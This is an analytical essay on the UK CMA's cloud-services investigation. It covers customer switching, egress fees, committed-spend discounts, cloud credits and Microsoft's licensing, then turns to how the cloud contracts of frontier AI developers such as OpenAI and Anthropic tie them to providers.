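The CMA found that fewer than 1% of customers switch each year. The 2022 figure in its *Appendix H* is much lower, at 0.09%, or 41 of 47,031 customers. Those customers accounted for 0.13% of the three main providers' revenue.

To find customers that had switched clouds, the CMA compared lists of customers that had spent more than $1,000 in a year with AWS, Microsoft or Google. It counted a customer as having switched if its spending with one provider fell by at least 85% from one year to the next and its spending with another rose by at least 60% of the amount lost. A company that cut its Microsoft bill by $10,000 and raised its AWS bill by $6,000 would count if the cut was at least 85% of its old Microsoft bill.

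This method misses customers that moved to smaller providers, moved only some of their work, or appeared under different names on different lists. It also covers one year at a time, so it can miss a move that takes 18 months, and the biggest customers are likely to take the longest. Most of the switchers that the CMA found were small, spending roughly $1,000 to $5,000. Even if the true switching rate were ten times the CMA's figure, it would still be below 1%.

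AWS and Microsoft submitted a survey by the polling firm Public First that showed more switching. It asked companies whether they had ever switched one of their cloud providers. The CMA pointed out that a company could answer yes after moving only a few workloads, perhaps while keeping its old provider.

The CMA's *Appendix I* estimates that 7.5% of customers used at least two clouds in 2023, and that they accounted for 40.8% of spending. Only about 2% of customers spending less than $10,000 a year used more than one, compared with 50–60% of those spending more than $20 million.

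A large company with teams on both AWS and Azure can put its next project on either one, which gives it some bargaining power even if it never moves an old project. However, customers that used two clouds typically spent about 80% of their money on one of them. The CMA also could not tell whether a customer's clouds worked together or served departments that had little to do with one another.

### Barriers or satisfaction

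Microsoft told the CMA that customers are generally satisfied and would switch if they had a reason to. In the CMA's *Appendix O*, large customers that had never considered switching often said they were happy with their provider or had joined it only recently. One said its provider had continued to "meet and exceed" its requirements.

Egress fees were rarely customers' main complaint. One customer said the fees had never exceeded 0.5% of its monthly bill, and another doubted they would be among its ten most important considerations. In interviews that the research firm Jigsaw conducted for the CMA, customers named technical difficulties more often than egress fees, though those with large amounts of data were more likely to worry about the fees. One customer moving from Google to AWS said the fees had influenced which data it took.

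The CMA warned against reading too much into how seldom customers mentioned egress fees. A business that decides a move is technically impractical may never calculate the fee, which might become an obstacle if the technical work got easier. While the technical barriers remain, though, abolishing egress fees alone would probably not persuade many customers to leave.

Some customers stayed because they saw little to gain from switching. They told the CMA that AWS, Microsoft and Google offered much the same features at similar prices and soon copied each other's improvements. If the best rival offer is only 2% better and moving costs 5%, it makes sense for a customer to stay. The customer may still be dissatisfied, but removing the cost of moving would gain it at most 2%.

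Cloud providers' offers can be similar and still all be too expensive. The CMA found that AWS and Microsoft had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital in cloud services. It attributed this mainly to the small number of providers and the difficulty of entering the market, and said that barriers to switching made the harm worse. It estimated that UK customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if prices were 5% above the competitive level, but gave this figure as an illustration and did not claim to have measured the overcharge.

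Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, studied the market before the CMA did. Its 2023 *Cloud services market study final report* concluded that providers compete mainly for customers moving into the cloud for the first time. Switching costs would produce this pattern, but so would a young market. Most of the firms interviewed for Ofcom were still moving in and had hardly begun to think about moving out. The young-market explanation should weaken with time, since a company that joined in 2019 and signed three-year contracts would have had two chances to leave by the end of 2025.

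The interviews cannot show what share of the other 99% stay because of barriers, since the CMA did not choose a representative sample and a customer can have several reasons for staying. The evidence is strongest for technical barriers, because customers named them most often and could say how many months and people a move would take. Egress fees matter to a smaller group of customers with a lot of data, and to those that want to connect two clouds.

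A customer's satisfaction can also change over time. One customer initially told the CMA that it was "broadly satisfied" with its provider's prices and service, but later reported that the provider had become tougher in negotiations, giving it less credit for its existing business and pressing it to spend more. One account doesn't establish a pattern, but it is what the theory of switching costs predicts. A customer can be satisfied for years and discover that it is locked in only when the terms get worse.

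## Committed-spend discounts, cloud credits and software licences

Egress fees and technical barriers make it harder to move existing work out of a cloud. A customer's next project has little data to move and no old code to rewrite, so rival providers ought to be able to compete for it. Committed-spend discounts, cloud credits and Microsoft's licence terms could make that harder. The evidence mostly supports the CMA's conclusion that, of the three, only the licence terms harm competition at present, but the CMA's reasons for clearing the discounts hold only while customers' spending keeps growing.

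### How a discount can shut out a rival

Suppose a customer needs 100 units of cloud services at a list price of £1 each. Eighty of them are too difficult to move from the current provider, but the customer can buy the other 20 from any provider. The CMA calls the 80 units "sticky" demand and the other 20 "contestable" demand. The current provider offers 10% off the whole bill if the customer commits to buying all 100 units, which reduces the bill to £90.

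If the customer gives the 20 units to a rival, it loses the discount and pays the full £80 for the units that have to stay. The rival can therefore charge no more than £10 for its 20 units, or 50p each. It has to offer 50% off to match a 10% discount because it must also make up for what the customer loses on the other 80 units. If 50 units were contestable, the customer would pay £50 for the rest and the rival could charge £40, or 80p a unit, which is a 20% discount.

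In general, the rival's discount has to equal the provider's discount divided by the contestable share of the customer's demand. If only a tenth of the demand is contestable, a rival can match a 10% discount only by supplying that tenth for free. Even a 2% discount can be a serious obstacle. In an example from the CMA's provisional report, a customer has 1,000 sticky units and 30 contestable ones, and a rival would need to offer about 69% off the contestable units to overcome the discount. With 100 sticky units, about 9% would be enough.

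A customer that misses one spending target may still qualify for a smaller discount. In another of the CMA's examples, a customer has 78 sticky units and 22 contestable ones. It already gets 10% off for buying at least 75 units, and its provider now offers 11% if it commits to 95. A rival that wants five units or fewer only has to match the 11%, because the customer can still meet its commitment. If the rival won a sixth unit, the customer would lose the extra percentage point on everything it still buys from its existing provider, so the rival would have to offer about 27% off all six. That falls to 20% for ten units and about 15% for all 22.

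Now suppose that each unit costs the rival 85p. Selling five units at 89p earns it 20p, while selling all 22 at the price needed to win them earns it only 10p. The rival could sell all 22 without a loss, but it makes more money by selling only five.

Discounts like these could therefore harm competition in two ways. A small provider might be unable to match them and never grow large enough to bring its costs down. A large provider might be able to match them but prefer to win occasional projects that aren't covered by a commitment, so it would compete little for the biggest providers' existing customers.

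### The CMA's test of the discounts

A very small proportion of AWS's and Microsoft's UK customers have committed-spend agreements, but those customers account for a significant share of all cloud spending. Most of the large customers the CMA asked said an agreement with their main provider was likely to influence where they put new work and whether they moved existing work elsewhere. Some businesses told Jigsaw's interviewers that they used services they did not need, or moved more work into the cloud than they had to, to reach their spending target.

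The CMA then tested whether rivals could compete with the discounts, starting from an analysis that AWS had submitted. It took a set of AWS's agreements and modelled each customer's spending growing by 10% to 150%, in one-percentage-point steps. It assumed that all existing spending would stay with AWS and that rivals could compete for all the growth. For each case, it calculated the discount a rival would need to offer to win the growth and compared this with AWS's profit margin before the discount. If AWS earned 15% after giving a 10% discount, for example, the CMA would assume that a rival with the same costs could go 25% below the list price before losing money.

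The CMA made AWS's analysis stricter in two ways. It included rivals that were much less profitable than AWS, since a small provider might earn AWS's margins if it reached AWS's size. It also left part of the customer's growth outside the new commitment, to see when a rival would earn more by competing for that part alone.

| Share of cases in which a rival passed | Rival as profitable as AWS | Rival much less profitable than AWS |
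|---|---|---|
| Able to win all the new spending without a loss, by number of cases | 99.9% | 98.4% |
| The same, by value of commitments | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| Better off competing for all the new spending than for the uncommitted part, by number of cases | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| The same, by value of commitments | 99.2% | 94.7% |

Growth in customers' spending explains much of this. Suppose a customer spends £100 a year, none of which it can easily move, and would lose a 2% discount on its whole bill if it gave new work to a rival. If its needs grow by £10, the rival has to offer 22% off the new work to make up for the lost discount, but if they grow by £50, it has to offer only 6%. The CMA found that AWS customers' spending had on average kept growing fast after they joined, particularly among large customers, which are the most likely to have agreements.

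The CMA also considered how long the agreements last and how much of a customer's spending they cover. It found that customers usually left enough spending uncommitted for rivals to compete for. When it asked smaller providers how the large providers' discounts had affected them, only one gave examples. In its final decision, the CMA accepted that the agreements influence where customers put their work, but said that providers can profitably compete against them and that the agreements do no harm in their current form.

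AWS objected to the idea of sticky demand, arguing that a rival can always offset the cost of switching with a better offer. The CMA conceded that treating all existing spending as sticky was a cautious assumption. Some large customers said they would be willing to move everything from AWS or Microsoft, others said they would move nothing, and many were in between. If less of the existing spending is sticky, rivals can compete more easily than the test assumed, which makes the favourable result more convincing.

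Counting every growth rate equally has the opposite effect, and may make the result look safer for a slowly growing customer than it is. Failures were more common when growth was low, but only 41 of the 141 steps cover growth of 50% or less. In the last test in the table, which is the hardest for a rival, 5.3% of cases failed by value. If all of those failures fell within the 41 low-growth steps, about 18% of the low-growth cases would have failed. Most rivals would still pass, but at a lower rate than the overall 94.7%.

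The CMA ran the test only on AWS's agreements, because Microsoft's data seemed less reliable and its discounts relate to commitments differently. It expected broadly similar results for Microsoft. Google alleged that Microsoft also ties cloud discounts to products such as Office, which would greatly increase the part of the bill that is hard to move to another provider. Microsoft denied this, and the CMA found no evidence of it.

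The CMA named two developments that could make the agreements harmful. One is a mature market, in which customers have moved most of their work into the cloud and sticky demand makes up much more of their bills. The other is a change in how AWS or Microsoft calculates discounts, such as having fewer or wider bands. A customer that moves a project elsewhere drops to a slightly lower discount if there are many narrow bands, but could lose several percentage points of discount on everything it buys if there are a few wide ones.

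The cloud market's rapid growth is only partly reassuring, because much of the new money has gone to generative AI. Total spending could keep rising quickly while the bills of banks and retailers level off, and the low-growth test would then apply to those customers. Smaller providers would probably suffer first, and customers later if they had fewer rival providers to choose from when renewing their agreements. AI developers' own spending commitments are far larger and raise separate questions.

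### Why Ofcom was more worried

In its 2023 study of the cloud market, Ofcom was concerned that committed-spend discounts encouraged customers to use one large provider for most of their needs, even when another had a better product. Ofcom referred the market to the CMA that October, despite opposition from Amazon and Microsoft, according to Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained*.

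The CMA did not really dispute what Ofcom said about customers' behaviour, but it also asked whether another provider could profitably win back customers drawn away by a discount. If so, the discount may be ordinary price competition. This is a better test of harm to competition, but it does not address all of Ofcom's concern. A discount that a rival could have matched can still lead a customer to put more of its work in one cloud, which raises the cost of leaving. Ofcom also needed only reasonable grounds for suspecting that something in the market harmed competition to refer it to the CMA, whereas the CMA had to decide whether it did.

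### Cloud credits

Cloud credits usually come with a maximum value and an expiry date. In October 2024, AWS offered start-ups up to $100,000 in credits, with up to $300,000 more for AI work. Microsoft offered up to $150,000, and Google offered up to $200,000, or $350,000 to AI start-ups. OVHcloud, a smaller French provider, also offered up to €100,000.

Civo, a small cloud provider, told the CMA that it could not compete with such sums. It said one large provider had offered a small provider's customer three years of free computing, and another had offered a different small provider's customer $500,000. Start-ups and small businesses are the natural market for companies like Civo, and they care most about price. Civo said these customers rarely come back once the credits run out, because by then they are locked in. Former employees of UKCloud, a British provider that went out of business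 in 2022, made much the same complaint and said the credits were getting bigger.

Small providers struggle to match large cloud credits. A $150,000 credit covers three years of bills for a start-up that spends $50,000 a year on cloud services. To match it, a small provider would have to serve the start-up for free for three years and hope that it survived, grew and stayed. A provider with thousands of start-ups can afford to lose money on most of them if a few become large customers.

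Start-ups like credits. The Startup Coalition, a lobby group, told the CMA that start-ups would have major concerns about any attempt to limit credits. Google supports the Startup Coalition, but Google Cloud also belongs to the Open Cloud Coalition, which told the CMA that the largest providers' credits were anti-competitive.

Jigsaw's interviews suggest that the lock-in is weaker than Civo thinks, at least in the early years. Some start-ups collected credits from several providers at once, and some planned to leave when the credits ended. One spent six months with IBM and then moved to Google, which had offered it $300,000 over two years to move everything over. But there were only a few interviews, and young companies have less code and data to move than they will later.

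The CMA decided that credits were too small to harm competition. It relied on Ofcom's estimate that they were worth a fifteenth to a tenth as much as committed-spend discounts, and about a quarter as much as discounts for reserving capacity in advance. That comparison covers the whole market, while Civo's complaint concerns start-ups and small firms, which account for little of the total. Credits could be a minor item in AWS's accounts and still decide most of the sales Civo hoped to make. The CMA's conclusion is reasonable for cloud services as a whole, but it did not show that small providers could compete for start-ups.

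In its final decision, the CMA said that harm could arise if the value of credits grew or their scope changed, but it gave no threshold. Providers already offer credits to established companies that move more work into the cloud, sometimes on top of a committed-spend agreement, so a wider scope is quite possible.

Restricting credits without making it easier to leave a provider would deprive start-ups of Klemperer's "bargain" and still expose them to the "rip-off".

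### Who may run Microsoft's software, and where

Many companies bought Microsoft software for their own machines long before they used the cloud. The CMA examined Windows Server, an operating system for servers; SQL Server, a database program; the Windows 10 and 11 desktop systems; Visual Studio, a programming tool; and office software such as Microsoft 365. It found that Microsoft had significant market power in each product because customers were unable or unwilling to give it up. A company that has run its payroll on Windows Server for fifteen years will probably want to keep doing so when it moves to the cloud.

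Its options depend on the provider it chooses.

| Software | On Microsoft's cloud, Azure | On AWS or Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Server | Customers can reuse qualifying licences at no extra licence charge, or pay as they go | Customers generally have to pay for a new licence through AWS or Google, which buy it from Microsoft |
| SQL Server | Customers can reuse qualifying licences or pay as they go | Customers can bring existing licences or pay as they go |
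| Windows 10 and 11, Microsoft 365 | Available | AWS and Google cannot resell them and customers cannot bring their own, except for some Microsoft 365 licences on an Amazon service |

Microsoft calls its offer to existing licence holders the Azure Hybrid Benefit. To qualify, customers also need Software Assurance (a paid subscription that comes with extra rights) or a suitable subscription licence. The restrictions in the last row matter mainly to companies that want to run staff desktops in the cloud, a small part of the market.

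### What AWS and Google pay

The CMA compared the prices that AWS and Google pay Microsoft with what Azure customers pay for the same software. It kept the figures for AWS confidential but published ranges for Google in its provisional report. For Windows Server, Google's price was on average at least 1,000% higher than the price for Azure customers reusing their licences, and over 4,000% higher for some groups of customers. For SQL Server, Google generally paid more than Azure's pay-as-you-go customers, but the gap was far smaller. It almost disappeared for the largest customers under one assumption about which edition they used.

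Percentages this large are misleading on their own, because a customer reusing a licence pays Microsoft very little extra for it. The CMA also calculated the gap as a share of the customer's bill. For Windows Server, it was 20% to 40% of what the average customer in each size group spent on Azure's Windows Server machines, but no more than 10% of its total Azure spending.

In an invented example that fits the CMA's ranges, a customer pays £100 a month for a Windows Server machine on Azure, of which £3 is for the licence. Google has to pay Microsoft £38 for the same licence, so if it matched Azure's price, it would have £62 left to provide a machine for which Azure charges £97. Google could absorb the £35 difference much more easily if the customer spent £1,000 a month on cloud services in all and wanted one provider for everything.

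Customers differ in how they choose, so the CMA gave more weight to values between these extremes. Its *Appendix T* uses 2024 data to estimate what Microsoft would have paid for licences at its rivals' prices. For Azure customers that used both Windows Server and pay-as-you-go SQL Server, the licences would have cost Microsoft 70% to 100% of these customers' average spending on the relevant machines and SQL Server licences, and 5% to 30% of their average spending on all Azure services.

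### Microsoft's defence and the gap in usage

Microsoft (2025) objected that the provisional report prioritised the wrong evidence and overlooked how well competition was working for customers. On licensing, it told the CMA that the Hybrid Benefit mattered little and was becoming less relevant. The share of its UK Windows Server customers using it had fallen from 40–50% in 2020 to 20–30% in 2023.

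The CMA replied that these figures count small and large customers equally. Measured by use, licences under the Hybrid Benefit covered 40–50% of Windows Server activity on Azure in 2024, up from 30–40% in 2022. Customers that used the benefit for at least some of their machines accounted for 70–80% of all spending on Azure. Both sets of figures can be right, since small companies without old licences have been joining Azure while large ones with thousands of licences do most of the spending. The CMA's measure is a better guide to how much business Microsoft's rivals stand to lose.

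Microsoft also said that AWS and Google make money on its software, charging 10–20% more at list prices than the licences cost them. The CMA answered that higher costs can weaken a competitor while it is still profitable, because it will usually raise its prices or compete less hard. Google earned a margin of less than 15% on Windows Server work from 2021 to 2023, but that figure excludes customers it lost because it could not match Azure's price.

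In Microsoft's view, AWS and Google could have absorbed the cost. AWS called the idea of buying customers a second copy of a licence they already owned "an economic absurdity". The evidence on what rivals did is mixed. One provider said it had tried to absorb Microsoft's price rises but then had to pass them on, while another had historically kept its prices steady.

Microsoft has a better case for customers without existing licences. It submitted list prices for five types of Windows machine, and AWS charged no more than Azure for any of them. Google charged between 5% and 93% more for most of them. The CMA warned that Microsoft had chosen the examples and that list prices exclude discounts. Even so, the evidence that AWS is at a disadvantage is much stronger for customers that already own Microsoft licences.

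The CMA also found that customers' average use of Windows Server in 2023 was more than three times as high on Azure as on AWS and more than four times as high as on Google Cloud. In a like-for-like comparison of pay-as-you-go use in 2022, SQL Server use was more than six times as high on Azure as on AWS and more than nine times as high as on Google Cloud.

Some of this would have happened anyway, since people who like Microsoft's software may also like its cloud, and AWS and Google sell their own databases. The CMA accepted that it could not prove what caused the gap, but thought licensing had played some part because the gap was so large and some customers said licence prices had influenced their choice. The price gap is firmer evidence because it puts AWS and Google at a disadvantage whatever customers prefer.

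The CMA concluded that Microsoft had the ability and the incentive to weaken its rivals, and that its licensing was doing so. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the case using the economic concept of partial foreclosure, in which rivals stay in the market but cannot compete as well. The incentive comes partly from the size of the two rivals, AWS and Google. A customer put off AWS by the price of Windows Server will probably find the same problem at Google, so it is likely to end up on Azure.

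AWS and Google bear the direct harm. Customers with Microsoft licences who would prefer AWS or Google must pay more or settle for Azure. Other Azure customers may also pay more because Microsoft faces weaker competition for their business, but the CMA did not calculate how much more. Smaller cloud providers can generally offer Microsoft's software on terms similar to Azure's, but the CMA saw very little evidence that this had helped them grow. The CMA's later *Proposed decision* (2026) would give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, allowing the CMA to impose tailored rules on the company.

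### The complaints in Brussels

CISPE, a trade association of cloud providers in Europe, complained to the European Commission in November 2022 that Microsoft's licensing made its software more expensive to run on other clouds. In a July 2024 settlement, Microsoft promised CISPE's European members a way to run its software on their own platforms at prices comparable with Azure's, and CISPE withdrew the complaint. The settlement did not cover Google or AWS, although AWS is a CISPE member.

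Google made its own complaint in September 2024, saying that companies moving Windows Server to a rival's cloud faced a 400% mark-up. In November 2025, shortly after the Commission opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act, Google withdrew the complaint, saying those investigations would examine the problem. Neither complaint led to a ruling on whether Microsoft had broken competition law, so we can infer little from either outcome about who was right.

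Frontier developers have little need for Windows Server because they generally train their models on Linux, which is free. Licensing is more likely to affect them through customers that choose Azure to reuse existing licences and then buy AI models there.

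## The cloud contracts of frontier developers

Frontier developers mainly buy accelerated compute, which few other customers use and ordinary cloud infrastructure cannot replace. This was one reason the CMA thought AI had not yet changed competition in the wider cloud market. For the same reason, the CMA's figures on switching and discounts are a poor guide to OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Why the general evidence does not carry over

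The CMA's switching rate for 2022 covered 47,031 customers. If 20 of them were AI developers and all 20 had switched that year, they would have added at most 0.04 percentage points to the rate. The CMA's method would also have missed a developer that kept its first cloud and put its next training run on another.

The CMA's test of committed-spend discounts has a similar problem. It modelled customers whose spending grew by 10% to 150%, which suits a business moving its systems into the cloud over several years. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure rose by about 77% in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A developer of this size also negotiates its own terms, so list prices are a poor guide to what it pays. Its cloud provider may also own part of it.

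Portuese's complaint that the CMA gave AI too little weight has become stronger since the decision. In July 2025, the CMA described selling access to AI models as a relatively small part of the hyperscalers' business. But in the year to June 2026, Microsoft received $24.1 billion from its agreements with OpenAI, according to 陆 (2026), *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. That is more than all UK customers spent on cloud services in 2024.

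### The cost of moving the data

Suppose a developer wants to move five petabytes (five million gigabytes) of training data out of AWS. Text alone would fill far less, but the amount is plausible for a company that also trains on images and video. AWS's US list price for sending data over the internet starts at 9 cents a gigabyte and falls in steps to 5 cents beyond about 150 terabytes. The first 150 terabytes would cost about $12,000 and the rest about $242,000, for a total of about $254,000.

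The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI had spent about $490 million on training Grok 4. The egress fee would be about 0.05% of that. Even if AWS charged its top rate of 9 cents for every gigabyte, the fee would be $450,000, less than 0.1% of the training cost.

Moving a finished model to another cloud costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and would cost about $170 to transfer.

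Budgets have also grown since Grok 4. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). That is about $54 million a day, so the $254,000 fee would equal less than seven minutes of spending. Copying the data takes nearly five days over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, but the developer can keep using the old machines in the meantime.

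A developer that copied all five petabytes to another cloud every month would pay about $3 million a year in egress fees. The small businesses in the CMA's figures could pay 5% or 10% of their annual bill. The fee is too small to affect a frontier developer's choice of provider, so regulators could abolish it without changing where anyone trains a frontier model.

### What does tie a developer to a provider

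The staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published the most detailed official account of the ties between cloud companies and AI developers in January 2025, in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The FTC had ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about their agreements. Its staff found that the cloud companies had obtained equity or rights to a share of the developers' revenue, and in some cases exclusivity and a say in the developers' decisions. The developers had to spend much of the money invested in them on their investors' cloud services.

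FTC staff worried that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get chips and engineers, raise the partners' switching costs, and give cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lacked. They did not conclude that any partnership broke the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman a few days later, dissented from part of the report.

An equity stake does not necessarily give a cloud company much control. Court filings that the New York Times obtained in 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights and no seat on its board. But a stake gives the investor a reason to want the developer to succeed, even when the developer competes with the investor's own models.

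Minimum-spend contracts tie a developer to its provider much more strongly than ordinary committed-spend discounts, which a rival can overcome by cutting its price far enough. Suppose a developer has promised to spend £10 billion with its provider next year, and a rival offers the same computing for £6 billion. If the developer moves, it pays the rival £6 billion and still owes the provider £10 billion. Even if the rival offered the computing for free, the developer would save nothing by moving. The rival can therefore compete only for what the developer needs above the minimum, or wait for the contract to end.

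Developers sign multi-year cloud contracts because they are cheaper than short-term ones. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, which it blamed mainly on a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations and $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than the same capacity under its multi-year contracts.

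Software can tie a developer to a particular chip. Engineers have to write low-level code, tuned to one chip design, that splits the calculations among thousands of chips and moves results between them quickly. Most clouds rent out Nvidia's GPUs, so a developer can take code written for those to another cloud. But code tuned to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium is much less useful on other clouds.

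Anthropic has spent heavily to avoid being tied to one kind of chip. It runs its work on Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs, and its own software assigns each job to a suitable chip. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), the company told investors that this software took years to build and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. A new developer would have to do the same work or depend on one kind of chip.

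A cloud provider can hold two kinds of exclusive rights. It may require the developer to use only its machines, which restricts the developer directly. Or it may be the only cloud allowed to sell the developer's models, which affects the businesses that want to buy them. Microsoft once had both rights over OpenAI.

### OpenAI's move to several clouds

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. In January 2025, it gave up this exclusivity in return for a right of first refusal, which let it match any rival's offer to supply new capacity. It gave up this right too in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business. The reorganisation left Microsoft with a stake of about 27%, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services.

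OpenAI was already buying computing elsewhere. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. In November 2025, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion deal with AWS.

Amazon and OpenAI announced a wider partnership in February 2026, in which Amazon would invest $50 billion. Amazon had paid in full by the end of July, for a stake of roughly 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. AWS's head of AI has since said that the two companies work together on model training (Haranas, 2026, *AWS, OpenAI Building AI Agents That Run For Years With ‘Elastic Pricing’*).

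Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models lasted longer than its hold over OpenAI's computing. 陆 dates the end of that right to April 2026, when the two companies revised their agreement again, although *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported it only in late July. By October, businesses could buy OpenAI's models on Azure, AWS or Google Cloud, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026).

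Some exclusivity remains. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Amazon полностью закрыла сделку с OpenAI на $50 млрд* that AWS is to be the only outside cloud provider for Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that run AI agents. This right is much narrower than Microsoft's old one, since it covers one product and leaves the models on sale everywhere. The revised terms also allow Microsoft to compete with OpenAI using its own models, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026). Microsoft released seven of these models in June 2026.

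In 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought Microsoft had enough leverage to cripple OpenAI. Two years later, OpenAI had several suppliers and could sell its models through all three hyperscalers. A successful developer can evidently renegotiate, though in return OpenAI promised to keep buying a very large amount from Microsoft.

### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic began spreading its work among several suppliers at an earlier stage, but its largest contracts are now so long that it could not leave any of the three hyperscalers cheaply. The figures in the table come from SpaceX's filing and from Sean and Forlini's reporting on the filings Anthropic made before its November 2026 stock-market listing.

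| Supplier | Amount | Period | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, over several deals | May 2026 to 2029 | Either side could end the original deal with 90 days' notice |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not put it right; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
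| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Breach by Microsoft, or capacity that it has not delivered |

The Google figure excludes additional TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic expects to cost between $125 billion and $150 billion. Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft was $30 billion when the companies announced their partnership in November 2025, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

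In a filing on 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported a total of $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all of it for computing and infrastructure. Eight days later it raised the total to $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of this is due in the 12 months after September 2026, about half of the total is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest is spread from 2031 to 2045.

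Some of this may not be spent. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), about $213.8 billion of the earlier total depended on contractual conditions or came with rights to terminate. The rest, more than three-quarters, was firm.

Rival cloud providers could still compete for Anthropic's business if the company keeps growing quickly. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or about $39 billion a year at that rate, and it has already committed to $70.7 billion for the following 12 months. Very roughly, its bill would have to grow by almost 80% before it needed more than it has committed to buy. The bill grew by nearly that much in the third quarter alone. If Anthropic's growth slows sharply, however, its existing suppliers could have most of its business for years.

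SpaceX's deals with Anthropic show how open this market was in 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 under their first deal, which came weeks after Anthropic signed its ten-year contract with Amazon. If Anthropic also uses all the capacity in the later deals, SpaceX will receive about $33 billion a year on average. Sean puts the three hyperscalers' combined minimums at about $34 billion a year. A newcomer to cloud services could therefore win about as much of Anthropic's business as those minimums guarantee to all three hyperscalers.

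Anthropic is also preparing to rely less on cloud companies, most of which compete with it. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, partners will find the sites and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing from them. Forlini reports that its rent over five-year leases comes to $125.2 billion, excluding interest. Anthropic will still depend partly on its suppliers, because some of them are helping to finance its computing. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, could provide up to $42 billion, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion.

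### What the CMA decided about the partnerships

The CMA looked at five partnerships under UK merger law, separately from its cloud investigation. It can review a deal only if one company gains at least "material influence" over the other, which is less than control, and the businesses are large enough. At the time, this normally meant that the target had UK turnover above £70 million or that the two companies had a combined share of at least 25% of some UK market.

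| Partnership | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024: no power to review | Microsoft had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024: cleared | Microsoft had in effect taken over much of the business by hiring its team, but Inflection was too weak a competitor for this to matter |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: no power to review | Neither size test was met |
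| Google and Anthropic | November 2024: no power to review | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: no power to review | Microsoft had had material influence since 2019 but had not moved up to control |

The CMA decided whether a partnership harmed competition only in the Inflection case, and never reached that question in the other four. When it closed the OpenAI case, it warned against treating the decision as a "clean bill of health". Narechania and Sitaraman might say that the trouble with relying on competition law is that a provider can influence a developer through contracts without owning enough of it to trigger a review.

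The decision on Amazon and Anthropic is also the most likely to come out differently today. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its UK turnover is almost certainly above the threshold. The CMA would still need a new deal that gave Amazon more influence. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest another $5 billion in Anthropic and up to $20 billion more later, on top of the $8 billion it had already invested, but investing more does not necessarily give Amazon more influence.

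### Who depends on whom

陆 estimates that OpenAI may have accounted for about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in the year to June 2026. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of that period. If OpenAI moved its work elsewhere or could not pay, Microsoft would lose most of its AI revenue, so in this partnership the cloud provider depends heavily on its customer.

Amazon depends on Anthropic in a different way. Anthropic's minimum spending makes up about 19% of the business that AWS has signed but not yet delivered. Amazon's stake in Anthropic also accounted for most of the $53.4 billion in pre-tax non-operating income that Amazon reported for the second quarter of 2026. Amazon therefore gains when Anthropic does well, even if Anthropic's models outsell Amazon's own.

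Anthropic cannot easily reduce what it owes, but its customers can leave at short notice. In June 2026, according to Kahn, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, less than a sixth of what it must pay for computing and other commitments in the year from September. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that its annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the spending to pay off. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a growth forecast near the tenth percentile of what it thinks possible, so that it could still pay if demand fell short. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 and raised another $81.3 billion in November by listing its shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut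 after record IPO* (2026).

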